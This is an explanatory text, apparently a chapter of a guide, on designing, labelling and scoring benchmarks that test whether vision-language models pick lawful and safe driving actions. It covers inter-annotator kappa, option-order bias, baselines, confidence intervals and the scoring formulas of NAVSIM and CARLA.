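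Two people should label the same actions separately, before they discuss them. Suppose they judge 100 actions for safety, and each marks 10 as unsafe:

| | B: safe | B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A: safe** | 85 | 5 |
| **A: unsafe** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 actions, but most actions are safe, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random. If each of them called a random 10% unsafe, both would say "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would say "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for 82% agreement by chance.

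Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had called half the actions unsafe and they had still agreed on 90% of them, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

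The low value reflects a real problem. With A's labels as the answer key, B would score 90% but miss five of the ten actions that A calls unsafe. A model's score for noticing dangerous actions will therefore depend heavily on whose labels are used.

Zhang and colleagues use kappa to compare the decision a model states with the trajectory it plans. For MindDrive's yielding actions, stop and slow, the two disagree 19.8% of the time. Unrelated outputs with the same frequencies would disagree about 24% of the time, so kappa is only 0.16.

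Kappa can be low even when annotators disagree on only a few cases, because unsafe actions are rare, so authors should print the full table next to it. It is also imprecise in small samples. In the example with 100 actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Several hundred doubly labelled actions would be a more reasonable minimum.

Designers should calculate kappa separately for compliance and safety because annotators tend to disagree about them for different reasons. Annotators can usually settle a disagreement about compliance by finding the right statute, and a third person with legal training can decide the rest. Two annotators with the same facts may still disagree about safety because one accepts a risk that the other does not. A more precise rubric may help. If it doesn't, the designers should mark the action as contested and publish scores with and without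 the contested actions. Deleting the contested actions would make the test look cleaner but remove many of the borderline cases that a careful driver has to handle.

### Scenes with no acceptable action, or nothing but acceptable ones

In some scenes, no action on the list is both compliant and safe. An explicit "stop and wait" action prevents most of these cases, such as DriveReg's right turn at a red light in Singapore. Some cases remain, for example when the car is too close to an obstacle to stop and the only way round it crosses a solid line.

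Some scenes have no action that is both compliant and safe, which limits how well a model can score when it has to choose one. If 5% of the scenes are like this, the highest possible score is 95%. Designers should publish the number of such scenes and score them separately. These scenes are still useful in the judging task, where the correct answer is to reject every action.

Labeling the least bad action "acceptable" so that every scene has an answer would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues do something similar on seven of their 196,769 training frames. No decision is admissible in these frames, so the program falls back on the expert's decision, even though it has just ruled that decision out. So few frames can't do much harm in training, but in a test, each would have a wrong answer marked as correct.

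A far more common problem is that too many actions are acceptable. In 40.5% of Zhang and colleagues' labelled training frames, all four decisions are admissible, so no choice could be wrong. On average, 2.67 of the four are admissible, so a model choosing at random would be right about two thirds of the time. That is fine for training a planner to carry out different decisions in the same scene, which is their purpose, but a task that tests a model's choices should use mostly scenes with one or two acceptable actions. The 2024 version of DriveReg went furthest, treating "the compliant and safe action" as the single correct decision in each real scene, but that only works if the annotators have confirmed that there is exactly one.

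### Coarse actions and missing facts

One written scenario from 2024 shows how a coarse action can undermine a label. The ego vehicle turns left on red from a one-way street into another "at constant speed", and the answer key marks this as compliant and safe. But section 8 of Chapter 89 allows the turn only after a stop, which a car moving at constant speed has not made. The annotators may have assumed an earlier stop, but the published scenario does not mention one. On a literal reading, GPT-4o was correct to answer "not compliant", though this was counted as an error.

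Designers can avoid this by attaching a specific motion to each action. In Commit2Drive, "accelerate" means gaining 1.5 metres per second over three seconds. "Slow" means losing 1.5 metres per second or 30% of the current speed, whichever is more. For "stop", the program first tries fairly gentle braking and, if that ends in a collision, harder braking up to 4.45 metres per second squared. The "stop" label therefore describes the best the car could do within that limit, while each of the other labels describes a single typical motion. Designers should either use the same approach for every action or report where it differs.

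Specifying the motion precisely also shows when an action is impossible. For "stop", Zhang and colleagues require the car to be at rest within three seconds. Under their braking limit, a car travelling faster than about 40 km/h cannot stop in time and can yield only by slowing down. Annotators should have a "not possible" label for such cases, since neither "safe" nor "unsafe" fits.

If a motion may vary too much for one label, annotators can judge its gentlest and most forceful versions. If both get the same label, the coarse action is good enough. Otherwise, the designers should split the action in two or remove it from that scene.

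Missing facts cause similar trouble. Hao and colleagues include the vehicle's speeds in DriveAction because a model cannot work them out from images alone. DriveReg's real scenes consist of front-camera images, which don't show a car coming up from behind. An annotator cannot judge from such an image whether a lane change or sudden braking is safe. Written scenarios can have the same gaps, so authors should check each one for:

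- the ego vehicle's speed and the speed limit
- the distance to the stop line, the crosswalk or the vehicle ahead
- the speeds of other road users, including any behind
- the state of the signal, and any sign that changes its meaning
- the type of lane marking on the ego vehicle's side
- the condition of the road surface

Annotators also need a "cannot tell" option. If many of them choose it for the same scene, the authors can add the missing fact.

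Annotators who know everything about a scene, including what happened next, will produce the most accurate labels, but some of those labels will rest on facts that the model never receives. It would be unfair to mark a model wrong for failing to foresee a car that came out of a hidden driveway. A good compromise is to have one annotator label each action with all the facts and another label it using only the model's input. Where the two labels differ, the scene measures luck as much as judgement, and the designers should either give the model the missing fact or drop the scene.

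### Labels copied from drivers

Some datasets treat what the driver did as the correct answer, which avoids the work of annotation. DriveAction contains 16,185 questions about 2,610 scenes, and its action labels come from the drivers' own use of the controls. Hao and colleagues argue that labels written afterwards do not capture what a driver intended at the time. This is reasonable, since the driver could see the mirrors and knew where the car was going. They also checked the data by hand over several rounds and removed illegal driving, accidental steering or acceleration, and abrupt stops with nothing in the way.

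Even after this cleaning, the label records only the action one driver took. It doesn't show whether other actions would have been acceptable, and several may have been just as lawful and safe. Going by the figures from Commit2Drive, a model that picked at random from the admissible decisions would match the expert's decision only about half the time. A test based on matching the driver would therefore give it a score of about 50%, even though it never made an unacceptable choice.

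Recordings of emergencies are especially poor sources of correct answers. A driver who swerves across a solid line to miss a pedestrian may have had room to brake instead. Another driver may swerve into the next lane without looking, find it empty by luck, and get the same label as a driver who checked first. The recording shows that the manoeuvre worked once, but annotators still have to decide whether it was lawful and whether it was a reasonable risk.

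Designers who want to use recorded driving should first measure how well the drivers behaved. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) compares four collections of recorded traffic on measures such as time to collision and adherence to speed limits. Designers can then correct individual labels. In Zhang and colleagues' training data, a traffic rule forbids the expert's decision in 2.4% of frames. They replace those decisions with "stop" wherever the car can stop without a collision.

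### A blind review of the labels

Labels that a program generates need checking too. For Commit2Drive (November 2026), Zhang and colleagues had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, review a sample of the labels. For each item, they gave the model six camera images of the scene and a list of facts from the simulator, but not the program's decision.

In part of the review, the reviewer judged 300 pairs of a scene and a decision, saying whether each decision would be safe and legal over the next three seconds.

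| The program's verdict | Pairs | Reviewer agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | 150 | 78 (52.0%) |
| Forbidden at a red light | 75 | 75 (100%) |
| Leads to a collision | 75 | 47 (62.7%) |

The overall agreement was 66.7%. Since half the pairs were admissible, chance agreement was 50%, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. That is low, but the disagreements are not necessarily labelling errors. The program had access to the other road users' later movements, while the reviewer was given only a single moment, which may explain why the reviewer missed 28 of the 75 collisions. The reviewer also rejected 72 of the 150 decisions that the program labelled admissible, so it may have been too cautious.

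When the reviewer and the program disagreed, Zhang and colleagues traced the cause rather than letting the reviewer overrule the program. This revealed a mistake in the original rules, which prohibited accelerating at a red light but allowed the car to keep its speed, even when the light was close. The rules also had no provision for stop signs. The researchers added two rules to fix these problems, which changed the set of admissible decisions in 3.4% of the labelled training frames, or about 6,700.

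Checking a sample of a few hundred could correct thousands of labels because a program had applied the same faulty rule everywhere. When people label each scene, a reviewer has to find each mistake separately. In DriveCombo, Ma and colleagues have people review 5% of the questions that pass the automatic checks. A type of mistake that affects 20 of those questions has about a 36% chance of not appearing in the sample.

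The reviewer also checked the sentences that state the decision in 600 frames. It found that 62.5% of the original annotations, which were used to train MindDrive, contradicted how the car actually moved, compared with 26.7% of Zhang and colleagues' new sentences. Part of that improvement may be due to the researchers revising their sentence templates over four rounds of review by the same model. Revising labels until a particular model accepts them can also build in that model's mistakes, so a different reviewer should do the final check. Here, human experts checked a random sample at the end.

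Zhang and colleagues asked the reviewer for a single verdict on "safe and legal", so it is unclear from a rejection which criterion the decision failed. Anyone who borrows this method to test compliance and safety should ask the reviewer about each separately.

The corrected rules still let a car keep its speed in some cases where it will then be unable to stop for a red light. A light counts as close if the stop line is within the distance the car would cover in three seconds at its current speed, plus 5 metres. A car doing 10 metres per second, 36 metres from the line, is just outside that range, so it may keep its speed. Three seconds later it is 6 metres from the line and needs about 7 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard. To prevent this, the program would also have to check that the car can still stop before the line once the action ends.

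## Putting the question to the model and scoring the answer

Once the labels are ready, a program can score both tasks. For the judging task, it compares the model's labels with the answer key. For the choosing task, it looks up the labels of the action the model picked.

### Scoring the judging task

Let $N$ be the number of actions across all scenarios. The correct marks for an action $a$ are $l_c(a)$ for compliance and $l_s(a)$ for safety, and a hat indicates the model's marks:

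$$\text{compliance accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a} \left[\hat{l}_c(a) = l_c(a)\right]$$

$$\text{safety accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a} \left[\hat{l}_s(a) = l_s(a)\right]$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the two marks match and 0 if they don't. Cai and colleagues score DriveReg and its competitors this way.

Suppose a test uses a nested rubric. A model spots every unsafe action in the test but calls every action lawful:

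| Correct labels | Actions | Model's labels | Compliance correct | Safety correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compliant, safe | 60 | compliant, safe | 60 | 60 |
| compliant, unsafe | 10 | compliant, unsafe | 10 | 10 |
| non-compliant, unsafe | 30 | compliant, unsafe | 0 | 30 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **70** | **100** |

The model never detects a breach of the law, but its safety accuracy is 100%. Every unlawful action is also unsafe under this rubric, so the model is scored correct on safety whatever its reason for objecting. A higher score on safety than on compliance is therefore weak evidence that a model understands danger better than law.

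GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in the 2024 version of DriveReg. Without the rulebook, it answered "compliant, not safe" for three of the seven actions that Cai and colleagues print, where the answer key has "not compliant, not safe". (In one of the three, the T-intersection, the key itself is doubtful.)

Accuracy also gives missed dangers and false alarms the same weight. If 10% of actions are unsafe, a model that calls everything safe scores 90% and misses every danger. A paper should also report what share of the unsafe actions the model caught and what share of the safe ones it wrongly rejected, and do the same for compliance.

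### Scoring the choosing task

In the choosing task, each scenario counts once. With $S$ scenarios, and $a_i$ as the action that the model chooses in scenario $i$:

$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} l_c(a_i) \qquad \text{safety rate} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} l_s(a_i)$$

$$\text{joint rate} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} l_c(a_i)\, l_s(a_i)$$

The product in the joint rate is 1 only if the chosen action is both compliant and safe. Here are the results of two models that each chose an action in the same 100 scenarios, under an independent rubric:

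| Chosen action | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| compliant and safe | 85 | 80 |
| compliant only | 5 | 10 |
| safe only | 5 | 10 |
| neither | 5 | 0 |
| **Compliance rate** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Safety rate** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Joint rate** | **85%** | **80%** |

Nobody could work out the joint rates from the other two rates. If both are 90%, the joint rate can be anything from 80%, when the failures never coincide, to 90%, when they always do. (Under a nested rubric it simply equals the safety rate.)

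Model A has the better joint rate, but it picked five actions that were both unlawful and unsafe, while model B picked none. Someone who worries most about a car running a red light into crossing traffic might reasonably prefer B. Publishing all four counts lets readers decide which model they prefer.

### Why a model can do well at one task and badly at the other

A model succeeds at choosing if it picks one acceptable action, but it succeeds fully at judging only if it labels every action correctly. Suppose a model correctly labels four of the five actions in each scenario, for an accuracy of 80%. If its one mistake is always to approve an unlawful action, and it then chooses that action, its joint rate is zero. Conversely, a model that always picks "go forward with deceleration" may do well at choosing without being able to judge any action.

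DriveReg did better at choosing actions than at judging them. On the real Boston scenes, it judged compliance with 94% accuracy and safety with 92%. When Cai and colleagues picked one of its approved actions at random, the scores were 98% and 97%. This is probably because wrongly rejecting a good action lowers the judging score but does not harm the choice as long as another good action remains. In the 2024 version, GPT-4o without the rulebook did worse at choosing, with 82% of its judgements correct but only 76% of its decisions.

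Picking at random from the approved actions adds noise to the result. A program can avoid this by averaging the labels of all the approved actions, so a system that approves two good actions and one bad one gets two thirds of a point. The designers also have to decide beforehand how to score a system that approves nothing. Counting this as a failure is the simplest rule, but if the car would then brake by default, scoring the braking is more realistic.

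A model can also choose well without fully understanding the scene, or the reverse. In DriveAction, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 tended to choose braking or slowing near moving hazards, even when it couldn't identify the most dangerous road user. On questions about driving efficiently, it could describe the scene well and still choose the wrong action.

Testers should therefore give the model both tasks on the same scenes. If it chooses an action it has labelled unlawful, better knowledge of the law won't fix the problem.

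### The order of the actions

Language models are often biased towards options in certain positions on a list. If "go forward with deceleration" always comes last and is usually acceptable, a model that tends to pick the last option will get credit for careful driving.

In *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, Zhang (2026) tested seven vision-language models and found that reversing the order of the answer options changed 3.5% to 36% of answers on most datasets. On MMMU, a set of difficult exam questions with images, it changed 30% to 45%.

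The effect isn't always this large. In *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), shuffling six options changed the accuracy of five of eight open models by no more than 2 percentage points on questions with misleading content. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomised the order of five options, and Claude chose the first one 22.1% of the time in scenarios about escalation, compared with the 20% expected from a model that ignores order. Difficulty may explain part of the variation. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba could detect the bias only in models with a base accuracy of roughly 60% to 95%.

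The usual remedy is to ask each question several times in different orders. With three actions, three prompts are enough to put each action in each position once. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) applies the same principle to longer lists. It reports average accuracy over all the orders and worst-case accuracy, which is the share of questions the model answers correctly in every order. The paper finds that order matters more as the list gets longer, which is another reason to keep the action set short.

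Worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model chooses the right answer in every position among the options, can lower scores substantially. In *Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 14 older models about videos of crashes, near-crashes and normal driving, with up to four options per question. The models' accuracy fell by 9 to 26 percentage points under this measure.

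That drop reflects guessing as well as position bias. A model that knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 47.5% on single questions with four options. It would score only about 30% if it had to answer each question correctly four times, because the chance of guessing right four times in a row is 1 in 256.

In a driving test, several actions may be acceptable, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. If reordering the options moves the model from "current speed" to "deceleration" and both are lawful and safe, its joint rate stays the same. Testers should separately count the scenarios in which reordering moves the model from an acceptable action to an unacceptable one.

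Another way to remove order effects is to ask about one action at a time, which suits the judging task. However, the model then cannot compare the actions. In Zhang's tests, scoring each option separately usually lowered accuracy. Separate scoring also produces ties when a tester uses the scores to pick a single option. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had four models rate each answer to general-knowledge questions from 0 to 100. For 5% to 21% of the questions, depending on the model, the tie-breaking rule determined whether the chosen answer was correct. Yes-or-no labels, like DriveReg's, produce even more ties.

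### Rules, definitions and explanations

A score without rules in the prompt measures what the model remembers about local law, and a score with them measures something closer to reading comprehension. Testers can separate the possible causes of failure by running three versions of the same test:

- **No rules:** the model relies on its training.
- **The correct rules:** the prompt includes the rules from the answer key.
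- **Retrieved rules:** the prompt includes whatever the system's own search returns.

The improvement from the first version to the second is due to rules the model didn't know or didn't think of. Any drop from the second to the third is due to the search. Any mistakes the model still makes when given the correct rules must come from misreading the rules or the scene, or from faulty reasoning. Cai and colleagues ran the first and third versions, and the retrieved rules raised GPT-4o's compliance accuracy on the hard scenarios from 86% to 95%.

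The correct rules can also reveal the answer. If the only rule in the prompt is a ban on overtaking at intersections, the model can guess that overtaking is the problem. Adding a few rules that don't apply makes the test more realistic, since a real search also returns such rules.

Adding text to a question doesn't always make a model more accurate. When Zeng and colleagues added explanations of driving terms to their questions, average accuracy rose only from 19.1% to 20.9%. Eight models improved, four got worse and two stayed the same. One model gained 14.5 percentage points and another lost 4.9.

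The prompt should also define "safe". Under a nested rubric, a model that uses the word in its ordinary sense will lose marks for calling a harmless breach safe, even though it judged the danger correctly. The prompt also has to name the city, unless recognising it is part of the test.

Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Hanna and Feng compared direct answers with answers given after reasoning, using four models and two sets of questions. Accuracy was higher with reasoning in seven of the eight comparisons, although some differences were within the margin of error. On one set, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose from 82% to 89%, and the share of its answers that changed with the order fell from 20% to 13%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy also rose, but its answers still changed with the order on more than half of the questions.

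Testers need to ask for the reasoning before the label. A language model writes from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the label can only justify it. But reasoning takes time, so a developer whose car will use short answers should test the model with short answers.

### Answers outside the list

A model may reply "stop and wait" when stopping isn't on the list, name two actions, or refuse to answer. Suppose this happens in 10 out of 100 scenarios, and 81 of the other 90 choices are compliant and safe. The joint rate is 90% if the tester drops the ten replies and 81% if the tester counts them as failures. Hanna and Feng report both kinds of figure. The two were nearly identical in most of their tests, but with some methods many answers were impossible to score and the gap was large.

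The main score should count these replies as failures, because a car needs an action it can carry out. The tester should still read them, because a reply such as "wait for green" in DriveReg's Singapore scene shows a fault in the list.

Some testers have a second language model match each reply to the nearest option. This lets them score harmless variations such as "slow down and continue straight", but the model can also match "stop at the line" to "turn right with deceleration", an action that may be illegal. A person should check a sample of the matches.

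A tester can also ignore the text and take the option whose letter the model assigns the highest probability. Every answer is then on the list, but *Bits or permutations?* cites earlier research in which written answers were less sensitive to the order of the options when the two methods disagreed. Many commercial models also don't reveal these probabilities. According to *GYROval* (2026), when a tester receives only text, the only workable correction for order effects is to change the order.

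### Baselines

A joint rate of 85% may be excellent or worthless, depending on what a program with no understanding of the scene would get. The simplest comparison is a random choice. Its expected score doesn't require any trials, because it is the average share of acceptable actions per scenario. On the Commit2Drive data, for example, it would be about 67%. A model with 90% on such a test has closed about 70% of the gap between random choice and perfection:

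$$\frac{0.90 - 0.67}{1 - 0.67} \approx 0.70$$

The other essential baseline is a program that always slows down. Most scenes in a test about traffic rules contain a reason for caution, such as a crosswalk or a work zone, so this program may easily beat random choice. If it scores 88% and a language model scores 90%, the test reveals very little about the model. The designers need scenes where slowing down is wrong, such as a fast road with a lorry close behind and nothing ahead. Other datasets may favour a different answer. Zeng and colleagues note that datasets of mostly normal driving reward a model for answering "Going Ahead".

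The equivalent for the judging task is to give every action the most common label. In the nested example above, labeling every action compliant scores 70%, and labeling every action safe scores 60%.

Testers can also hide the scene and ask the model to choose from the list of options alone. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), language models could often pick the right answer to a legal question from the options alone, and shuffling the options did nothing to prevent this. A list of driving options has a similar weakness, because "with deceleration" sounds careful in any scene.

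### How far chance can move a score

In the 2024 version of DriveReg, the system gave the correct output for 32 of 35 real scenes, or 91.4%. The result would probably have been different with another 35 scenes of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the system's true success rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

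Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of scenes, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat{p} = 32/35$ and $n = 35$, the interval runs from about 78% to 97%. The system could plausibly fail in anywhere from one scene in thirty to one in five. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, would give an upper limit above 100%.

Even a perfect score has a margin of error. For 30 correct out of 30, the Wilson interval extends down to 89%. Measuring a success rate near 90% to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 independent scenarios.

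Model A scored five percentage points higher than model B over 100 scenarios, but this isn't reliable evidence that A is better. Because both models faced the same scenarios, only those where one succeeded and the other failed help show which is better. The evidence for A is strongest if it succeeded wherever B did and in five more scenarios. Even then, if the models were equally good, the same one would win all five about 6% of the time.

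Actions from the same scenario aren't independent samples, because they share a scene description and a set of retrieved rules. If the search misses a ban on turning, the system may mislabel every version of the turn. The 76 judgements in the first DriveReg test came from only 30 scenarios. Treating all 76 as independent gives GPT-4o's score of 82% an interval of about 71% to 89%. If the judgements within each scenario were always right or wrong together, the test would contain 30 independent results, and the interval would be about 64% to 92%. The correct width is probably between these two.

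A good solution is to resample whole scenarios. The program draws 30 scenarios at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and keeps all the actions of each one together. It calculates the score, repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Hanna and Feng apply this method, called the bootstrap, to whole questions. If the designers wrote several versions of one scene, as in the example with the ball, the program should keep those together too. Repeating a question in a new order doesn't create a new sample.

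Cai and colleagues ran their main experiments with five random seeds and report a ± figure after each score, usually 0.01 to 0.04. These figures reflect how much the results vary between runs on the same scenarios, but not the larger uncertainty about how the system would do on new ones.

### Combining compliance and safety

Leaderboards need a single number to rank models. The table applies five ways of getting one, or avoiding the need for one, to models A and B:

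| Method | Model A | Model B | What it conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report both rates | 90% and 90% | 90% and 90% | whether the failures coincide |
| Require both (joint rate) | 85% | 80% | which criterion failed |
| Rank safety first, then compliance | 90%, then 90% | 90%, then 90% | almost all differences in compliance |
| Weighted average | 90% | 90% | trade-offs between the criteria |
| Multiply penalties (each failure halves the score) | 91.25% | 90% | what caused the loss |

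Reporting both the compliance rate and the safety rate gives a model credit for improving on either, without assuming how much each matters. Adding the four counts gives the full breakdown of the labels. However, this doesn't show which model is better overall when one is safer and the other more lawful.

The joint rate credits a model only for choices that are both compliant and safe. But it counts a harmless drift over a lane marking and a collision with a pedestrian as one failure each, so a model that fails mostly in trivial ways can rank below one that fails less often but dangerously.

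If models are ranked by safety first, even a tiny lead in safety outweighs any gap in compliance. A model with 90.1% on safety and 60% on compliance would rank above one with 90.0% and 99%. Testers can reduce this problem by treating safety rates as tied when the difference is within the margin of error.

In a weighted average, a high compliance score can offset a lower safety score. If safety counts for 70% and compliance for 30%, a model with 95% on safety and 70% on compliance gets 87.5%. A model with 85% on safety and 95% on compliance gets 88%, although it makes unsafe choices three times as often.

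Large weights in a combined score also magnify labelling errors. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, criticises the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a benchmark for simulated road users, because collisions and driving off the road make up half of its combined score. Some of the collisions in the data are only labelling errors.

When penalties are multiplied, every failure lowers the score substantially, however good the rest of the driving is. If any failure reduces a scenario's score to zero, the average score equals the joint rate. With milder penalties, a second failure in the same scenario lowers the score by less than the first, so A scores slightly higher here. The program has to multiply within each scenario and then average, because multiplying the two overall rates gives 81% for both models and hides the difference between them.

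For a test with a fixed list of actions, the joint rate and the four counts are enough. Benchmarks that score complete trajectories or whole journeys have more measures to combine, and two of the best known use multiplication to do so.

### NAVSIM: multiplied penalties and a human exemption

NAVSIM scores a planned trajectory of four seconds, based on recordings of real driving. The current version, described by Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, uses the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS):

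$$\mathrm{EPDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \cdot \mathrm{DAC} \cdot \mathrm{DDC} \cdot \mathrm{TLC} \cdot \frac{5\,(\mathrm{EP} + \mathrm{TTC}) + 2\,(\mathrm{LK} + \mathrm{HC} + \mathrm{EC})}{16}$$

| Part | What it checks | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | no collision that is the car's fault | 0, ½, 1 |
| DAC | stays on the drivable area | 0, 1 |
| DDC | keeps out of oncoming lanes | 0, ½, 1 |
| TLC | obeys traffic lights | 0, 1 |
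| EP | progress along the route | 0 to 1 |
| TTC | time to collision | 0, 1 |
| LK | keeps to its lane | 0, 1 |
| HC | continues its earlier motion smoothly | 0, 1 |
| EC | successive plans are consistent | 0, 1 |

A car that makes 80% progress, fails the check on successive plans and passes everything else scores 13/16, or 0.81. If it also drives 4 metres in an oncoming lane, DDC is ½ and the score falls to 0.41. If it runs a red light, the score is zero, the same as for a serious crash.

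The score rewards trajectories without a major failure, but it combines compliance and safety, so a low score could reflect a problem with either. It also covers only a few traffic rules and does not check speed limits or stop signs. Cautious driving scores fairly well, since a car that makes no progress but passes every other check gets 11/16, or 0.69.

The separate parts of the score are therefore worth reading. A baseline that keeps the same speed and direction passes the traffic-light check in about 99% of the original scenes, so someone who saw only that figure might think the baseline responds to traffic lights. Its overall score is only 11.4 out of 100, largely because it often leaves the drivable area.

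NAVSIM also does not penalize the model for some violations that the human driver committed in the same scene. Under the rule given in *CodeWAM* (2026), the model gets full marks for any part of the score on which the human driver got zero, and keeps its own mark on every other part.

According to *DriveWLA* (2026), this applies to every part except EC. Cao and colleagues introduced it so that the benchmark would not penalise a model for justified manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, or for labelling errors. They acknowledge that it could hide important failures, because human driving isn't always safe.

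The exemption applies whenever the human driver gets zero on a check, whatever the reason. If the recorded driver ran a red light out of carelessness, a model can run it too without losing any score. A partial mark doesn't trigger the exemption. Driving 2 to 6 metres in an oncoming lane within a one-second window gives a mark of ½, and 6 metres or more gives zero. A model that exactly copies a driver who drove 4 metres there therefore loses half its score, but it would lose nothing if the driver had gone 7 metres.

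A test with separate labels for compliance and safety needs no such exemption, since annotators can record justified breaches in their own column.

The full NAVSIM test has a second stage that uses artificial camera views from positions near the end of the first trajectory. The program averages the scores for these views, giving more weight to those closest to where the car ended up, and multiplies the result by the first score. Cao and colleagues compared the two-stage scores of 83 planners with their results in a closed-loop simulator, where each decision changes what happens next. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. They had to leave out traffic lights, lane keeping and EC, which the simulator couldn't score in this way, so the comparison provides little evidence about obeying signals.

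Papers also use the name "NAVSIM v2" for different tests. Cao and colleagues discourage reporting EPDMS on an older set of scenes without the second stage, but *CodeWAM* reports it that way. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses an asterisk to mark scores from a version of the evaluation software that predates a correction to the human exemption. Two scores may not be comparable if they differ in the set of scenes, the number of stages or the software version.

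### CARLA: route completion and infractions

CARLA is an open driving simulator with a public leaderboard. There, software drives a car along set routes and receives a score for each one. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the driving score is the percentage of the route completed, $R$, multiplied by a penalty $P$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $c_j$ is the coefficient for that type. These are the scores for a car that completes the whole route:

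| What happened | Sum of coefficients | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| no infractions | 0 | 100 |
| ran one stop sign | 0.25 | 80 |
| ran one red light | 0.40 | 71 |
| hit another vehicle | 0.70 | 59 |
| hit a pedestrian | 1.00 | 50 |
| ran four stop signs | 1.00 | 50 |

In the last two rows, running four stop signs on empty roads lowers the score as much as hitting a pedestrian, and nobody could tell from a score of 50 which of these happened. The penalty for running a red light is also the same whether the junction was empty or the car narrowly missed a cyclist. However, the formula does discourage excessive caution, because a car that stops before the end of its route loses points for route completion, and one that drives much more slowly than nearby traffic gets a penalty.

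Version 2.1 replaced an older formula in March 2025 because, as CARLA explains, developers had found that they could score higher by ending a run early than by trying to finish. Under the older formula, described in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied the score by a penalty coefficient. Suppose the coefficient was 0.7 and a car committed one infraction in every tenth of the route. After 30% of the route, its score would be 30 × 0.7³, or about 10. If it finished, its score would be 100 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 3.

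Under the new formula, with a coefficient of 0.4, the same car would have 14 points after 30% of the route and 20 at the end, so continuing raises its score. According to CARLA, stopping early is no longer a valid strategy, but this is true only if infractions are spread fairly evenly. A car that has completed 90% of a route without an infraction has 90 points, but if it runs a single stop sign in the last tenth, it finishes with 80.

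CARLA advises against comparing scores from the two versions because the new formula gives higher scores overall. It also provides a results file that lists the infractions on each route by type. If developers publish that file, readers can separate collisions from harmless breaches.

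## What tested models score and what the figures show

Cai and colleagues gave DriveReg's judging task to five language models, first from memory and then with the rules that DriveReg's search had found. The table shows their accuracy on the 60 hard written scenarios, 20 from each city. (The paper heads both compliance columns "without rules", evidently a misprint.)

| Model | Compliance, no rules | Compliance, with rules | Safety, no rules | Safety, with rules |
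|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 96% | 86% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 93% | 86% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88% | 95% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 95% | 88% | 90% |
| DriveReg (full system) | – | 99% | – | 94% |

The retrieved rules raised compliance accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points but safety accuracy by only 0 to 4. On the 300 normal scenarios, compliance rose by 1 or 2 points for four of the five models, probably because the models already knew the common rules. Retrieved local laws made more of a difference. For example, models often overlooked Boston's rule that drivers must stay in the right lane unless they are passing or preparing to turn left.

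DriveReg uses GPT-4o, so the last two rows differ mainly in the instructions. The full system has the model reason step by step, gives it a few worked examples, and makes it sort the rules into law and advice. These instructions added 4 points on each criterion. Most of GPT-4o's improvement in compliance came from the rules (9 of 13 points), while most of its improvement in safety came from the instructions (4 of 6 points). The instructions may have helped partly by explaining what counts as safe. The conference paper doesn't include the prompts for the other models, so it is unclear whether they were given the same definition.

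The ± figures in the paper cover only the variation between five runs on the same scenarios. DriveReg's 94% on safety has a ± of 0.02, which suggests a range of 92% to 96%. Treating the 60 scenarios as the sample gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 98%. The paper reports p-values below 0.005 for DriveReg but doesn't name the test. If the test compared the five runs, the p-values also leave out the uncertainty about new scenarios.

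### Do the models understand danger better than law?

On the 140 real scenes, the full system did clearly better than GPT-4o on compliance, but not on safety:

| City | Compliance: GPT-4o | Compliance: DriveReg | Safety: GPT-4o | Safety: DriveReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 86% | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Los Angeles | 91% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Singapore | 84% | 91% | 89% | 93% |

Without a rulebook, GPT-4o scored higher on safety than on compliance in all three cities. Cai and colleagues infer that vision-language models have learned general patterns of safe driving, such as avoiding pedestrians and keeping their distance, better than they have learned the exact law.

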